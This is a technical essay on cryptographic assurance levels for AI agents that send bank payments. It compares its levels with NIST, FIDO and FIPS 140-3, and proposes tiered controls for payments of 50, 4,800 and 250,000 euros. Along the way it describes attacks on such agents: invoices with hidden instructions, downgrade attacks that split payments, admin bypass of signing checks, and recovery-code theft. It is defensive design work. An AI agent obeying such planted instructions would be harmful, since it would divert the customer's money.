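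4. The bank checks all of these, along with any approval, and issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

An agent may pass a narrower mandate to another agent if its own mandate allows this, but it cannot lower the minimum level.

An ordinary passkey signs a hash, while ordinary software draws the summary that the person reads, so the approver lacks a trusted display. None of the four levels records whether the approver had a trusted display.

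Ganesan has not built a full Agent Authenticator or measured its speed or usability, and his security analysis is informal. An attacker with administrator rights on the Mac could bypass the authenticator's check on which program is requesting a signature. The signatures the attacker obtained would still carry a truthful "level 2" label, because the label describes where the key is, not who is using it.

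### What the established schemes measure

Older schemes also use numbered levels, but they rate different things. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's three levels for people who log in to US government services. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, rates authenticators, which are the devices or programs that hold the keys (*Security Certification*). FIPS 140-3 rates cryptographic modules, which can be a single part of a chip.

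| Scheme | What it rates | What level 2 requires | What the highest level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganesan | An agent's key and its surroundings | A key in dedicated hardware | Isolation of the agent's code (level 3) |
| Temoshok and colleagues | A person's login | Two factors, such as a password and a key; the key may be exportable | A non-exportable key, resistance to phishing, and a deliberate act by the person (level 3) |
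| FIDO Alliance | An authenticator | Isolation from the main operating system | Resistance to invasive attacks on the chip (level 3+) |
| FIPS 140-3 | A cryptographic module | Visible evidence of tampering, and separate roles for users | Protection against abnormal voltage and temperature (level 4) |

A bank can't treat one scheme's "level 2" as equivalent to another's. Someone who logs in with a password and a key kept in software can reach NIST's level 2, but the same key could be at Ganesan's level 0. NIST's level 3 requires a person to respond to each login request, for example by pressing a button. An agent that pays invoices overnight can't meet that requirement, no matter which chip holds its key.

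The schemes also differ in how hard evaluators try to break the product. At FIDO's level 2, an accredited laboratory reviews the manufacturer's documents. At level 3, which covers attackers who have the device in hand, the laboratory also tests for vulnerabilities. FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Level 3+* describes an attacker who has opened the chip and has professional laboratory equipment. The chip should resist that attacker for weeks to months. That would help in judging the risk from a stolen security key, but it doesn't show whether the mediator compared two account numbers.

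### What a certificate for the Secure Enclave covers

NIST's *Certificate #5025* (2025) shows how narrow such a rating can be. It gives a version of the Secure Enclave's key store an overall FIPS 140-3 level of 2. Apple (2024) defines the certified module as the key-store program and some of the hardware it uses, including the random number generator. The module ends at a "mailbox", an area of memory through which the operating system's kernel sends requests. An operating system, a mediator and a supplier list are all outside the module. Apple describes its hardware certificates as building blocks for further certifications of operating systems and applications, so a company's mediator would need its own evaluation.

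Even inside the chip, the certificate may not cover the payment signature. Its approved algorithms include encryption and hashing but no signature algorithm. Apple's document lists signing with a "Ref-key" among the non-approved services, so the validation does not cover it, though this does not mean it is weak. The document does not state whether the keys that outside developers create use this service. NIST also marks "non-invasive security" as not applicable, so the certificate is not evidence that the chip prevents leaks through timing or electromagnetic emissions.

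Certification is slow, too. Apple's *Secure Enclave Processor security certifications* lists this version with the operating systems of 2021, but NIST did not validate it until June 2025. In July 2026, Apple still listed every version from 2022 onwards as "Not yet certified". A bank that insisted on a certified Enclave would in effect require the company to run macOS from 2021, without years of security fixes. The list includes no certificate under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories test products against published requirements.

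Each of the four iPhone chips that Apple's document names, from the A9 to the A12, has one of the unfixable start-up flaws described earlier. NIST still listed the certificate as active in November 2026, and it runs until June 2030. The certificate can remain active because the flaws are in the main processor's start-up code, which is outside the certified module. But a bank that relied on the certificate's status would not learn about the flaws.

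### Fallback to weaker hardware

Programs often have a fallback for when the preferred hardware is missing. Baskaran and colleagues' Android software requests a key in StrongBox and uses the phone's trusted execution environment if there is no StrongBox. The user may not notice the difference, but the bank can check the phone's attestation certificate to see which one holds the key. The receipts that the software signs also have a field called `strongbox_backed`, but the app fills it in. A modified app could presumably write "true" there, so the bank should read the level from the certificate instead.

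A fallback to plain software is more serious, and in Sambrook and Sovio's prototype it would take a change to one line of configuration. However, a non-exportable key cannot move to the replacement, so the program has to create a new key, and the bank sees a public key it doesn't know. The bank should refuse orders signed with that key until the company has registered it with fresh evidence. It should never carry the old key's level over to a new one, and should treat a key without evidence as level 0.

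### Keys that exist on several devices

Many passkeys synchronise through a cloud account, so a person who buys a new phone can still log in. NIST bars such keys from its level 3 because they must be exportable. In Ganesan's design, a synchronised approval key could undermine the separation between the agent's computer and the approver's phone. If the employee's passkey also reaches the office Mac, the employee might approve a payment on the same compromised screen the agent uses. Ganesan recommends passkeys that stay on one device but does not require them.

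NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* explains two flags that a service can read. "Backup Eligible" means that the key can be copied to another device, and "Backup State" means that it has been. For a large payment, the bank should refuse an approval key with the first flag set, even if the second is not, because the key could be copied later. The bank should also ask for attestation, because a fake authenticator could otherwise report false flags.

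The counter in Ganesan's design can reveal a copied agent key, but only after a thief has used the copy. Suppose the company's last order was numbered 120. A thief with a copy signs an order numbered 121, and the bank accepts it. When the company sends its own order numbered 121, the bank sees that the counter has not increased and revokes the key, but by then it has paid the thief at least once.

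### Weaker ways back into an account

An employee who loses the phone with the approval key needs another way in, and an attacker can try the same route. Temoshok and colleagues call recovery the weak point in many authentication systems, and it is hard to avoid even under their own rules. Unless the owner originally proved their identity in person with a biometric, an account that supports level 3 logins has the same recovery requirements as a level 2 account. Two recovery codes obtained by different methods are enough, such as one the owner saved at enrolment and one sent by email. The saved code is meant to stay offline, but if someone has put it in a file on the Mac, an agent that reads files and email could find both.

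The bank can easily notice this weakening because it runs the recovery process. It should record how the customer got back in and limit the new key accordingly. After a recovery by codes, it could refuse the 4,800-euro payment until someone has confirmed the new key at a branch or with another already registered device. NIST requires a notification by post after a level 3 account is recovered, so a waiting period long enough for the letter to arrive would give the real owner a chance to object.

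### Tokens that outlive the check

Suppose the bank checks the Mac at 9:00 and issues a token that lasts until 17:00. At 9:10 someone turns off System Integrity Protection, and the Mac fails its next check. Unless the bank cancels the token when the check fails, a program can keep using it for almost eight hours. Temoshok and colleagues warn that access tokens, and the refresh tokens that renew them, can remain valid long after a person has left, and they tell services not to treat a token as a sign that the person is present. A session's assurance level may be lower than that of the login that started it, but not higher, and a level 3 session has to end within 12 hours.

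The bank should store the time and result of the latest device check with each token. It should refuse a payment if that check is too old for the amount, and cancel the refresh tokens when a check fails. Ganesan treats older services similarly. If a service accepts only an ordinary token, the authenticator may obtain one and keep it from the agent, but the authenticator records the action at level 1 or lower, even on a machine with a TPM.

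A simple rule covers recovery and tokens as well as the hardware:

*L*(payment) = min(*L*(key), *L*(enrolment), *L*(session))

A key in the Secure Enclave might be at level 2, but if the company enrolled it using only an emailed code, which is level 0, payments signed with it are also at level 0.

### Devices later found to be flawed

A device can lose its assurance level when researchers publish a flaw, even if the device itself hasn't changed. If Google revokes an Android attestation key, Baskaran and colleagues' system rejects new receipts from that phone but keeps the ones it has already verified. That is reasonable for receipts about reading web articles. But a bank that checked a payment key only at enrolment would keep accepting new orders signed with that key. The bank should check the manufacturer's revocation list and security notices again before each large payment.

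What the bank should refuse depends on what the flaw gives an attacker:

- If an attacker could have extracted the key, the bank should revoke it, even if an update has since fixed the device.
- If the flaw gives control of the operating system but not the key, the bank can suspend the key until the company has updated and cleaned the machine.
- If attackers can forge the attestation itself, the bank should stop accepting that model's evidence. The reported version number is then worthless, as it is for the AMD processors whose root secret Shen and Qin extracted.

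NIST says that leaving a compromised authenticator active is usually worse than canceling a sound one by mistake. But some services may not learn of a problem, because each holds a different passkey for the same person and, as NIST points out, there is no central revocation list. Ganesan proposes that the company's identity provider, the service that manages its logins, send revocation messages.

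To make devices harder to track, he proposes sending services only the level number, not the detailed evidence. But the bank then cannot search its records for customers with an affected chip. The verifier would have to keep those details and lower the level of affected devices when a flaw appears. The bank would depend on the verifier to do this quickly, and customers would have to trust it to keep their device details private.

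### A policy for 50, 4,800 and 250,000 euros

The following policy uses Ganesan's levels with illustrative limits. The bank enforces the limits because an attacker might control the company's Mac. All three payments may go only to accounts on a list the bank holds.

| | 50 euros | 4,800 euros | 250,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum level for the agent | 0 | 2, with attestation | 3, with the mediator inside the protected environment |
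| Approval | None | One person, on a separate device that shows the order | Two people, on separate devices, after one of them has phoned the supplier on a number already on file |
| If the only device is software-only | Pay, up to 200 euros a day in total | The agent prepares the order, and an employee enters and approves it in the bank's own app on a phone | The agent prepares the order, and two employees submit it at a branch |
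| If the only device has a known flaw | Replace the key, and treat the device as software-only | Suspend or revoke the key, and pay as in the row above | Suspend or revoke the key, and pay as in the row above |

Requiring hardware for a 50-euro payment would bring little benefit, because an attacker could misdirect at most 200 euros a day, and only to the company's existing suppliers. Without hardware, the bank can't tell level 0 from level 1, so setting the minimum at 1 instead of 0 would be pointless for an office Mac.

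For a 4,800-euro payment, level 2 guards against an intruder who would keep using a copied key after the clean-up, and the bank's list stops the payment to account B. The bank could stop requiring the approval if the company has set the account and the amount before the agent opens the invoice.

Adding a supplier to the list has to follow the rules for 250,000-euro payments, however small the first invoice is. Otherwise an attacker would add account B under the rules for 50-euro payments and then collect 4,800 euros.

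A payment of 250,000 euros could justify the cost of an exploit against macOS, and such an exploit defeats the mediator at level 2. Level 3 moves the account check out of the Mac's reach, though the server's operator may still be able to attack the hardware. Requiring two approvers also gives less protection than it seems to. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw an action's exact details approved 43.3% of forbidden actions. If two people made mistakes independently at that rate, both would approve about 19% of forbidden payments, and colleagues who rely on each other would probably do worse. The phone call is included because it doesn't depend on anything the attacker can display.

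A company without level 3 hardware can still make a 250,000 euro payment, but its agent is not authorized to send the order. This is a minor inconvenience for an office that makes only a few such payments a year.

### Keeping payments in the right row

An attacker who cannot meet the requirements for a 4,800-euro payment could request 96 payments of 50 euros. The daily limit of 200 euros would spread these over 24 days, but the bank should also add up payments to the same account over a month and apply the stricter rules once the total is large. Zagarella (2026), in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, calls this kind of attack a downgrade. The attacker makes the action look less risky so that a weaker check applies. For the same reason, the agent should have no say in how the bank classifies a payment.

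Zagarella's paper, an individual proposal to the IETF and not a standard, also describes how requirements could change as checks pass or fail. A single failed check immediately raises the requirement for that kind of action by one level. The requirement falls again only after the share of passed checks has stayed above a threshold for some time. Under such a rule, after one order for an unlisted account, a person would have to approve even the next 50-euro payment.

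Raising the requirement quickly after a failed check is sensible, because the failure may be the first sign of an attack. Lowering it after a run of good payments is harder to justify for an AI agent. A hundred correct payments show that the agent handles ordinary invoices, but not how it will respond to the first one with hidden instructions. An attacker could also send harmless invoices until the requirement drops. The bank could avoid this by letting successful payments return a raised requirement to its original level, but no lower.

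### People without suitable hardware

Strict minimum levels exclude some honest customers. For example, phones that no longer receive security updates lose Google's "strong" verdict. A Mac that can't run macOS 27 may have a working Secure Enclave but can't prove it through App Attest, so the bank would have to treat its key as level 0. The owner may have to buy a new computer to meet the bank's minimum.

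Excluding people whose devices fall short can also make fraud easier. NIST advises public services not to block synchronised passkeys just because they lack attestation. Few consumer products offer it, and the people turned away are likely to end up using codes sent by text message. NIST restricts those codes as less secure, and a fake website can capture them but not passkeys. NIST does recommend attestation for government staff and contractors, whose employer can choose their equipment.

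A bank could make a similar distinction between a person's access and an agent's authority. It could let a customer with an old phone log in, read statements and make payments with extra checks, but refuse to let software on that customer's computer send 4,800 euros unattended. This would mostly cause inconvenience, but it would affect some people more than others. A firm with new Macs can automate its invoices while a poorer competitor enters them by hand. Some employees cannot use a fingerprint or face sensor, and NIST requires services to offer them an alternative. A device with its own screen and a PIN, such as the Talisman, would help with both problems on the approver's side, but it would not raise the assurance level of the agent's own key.
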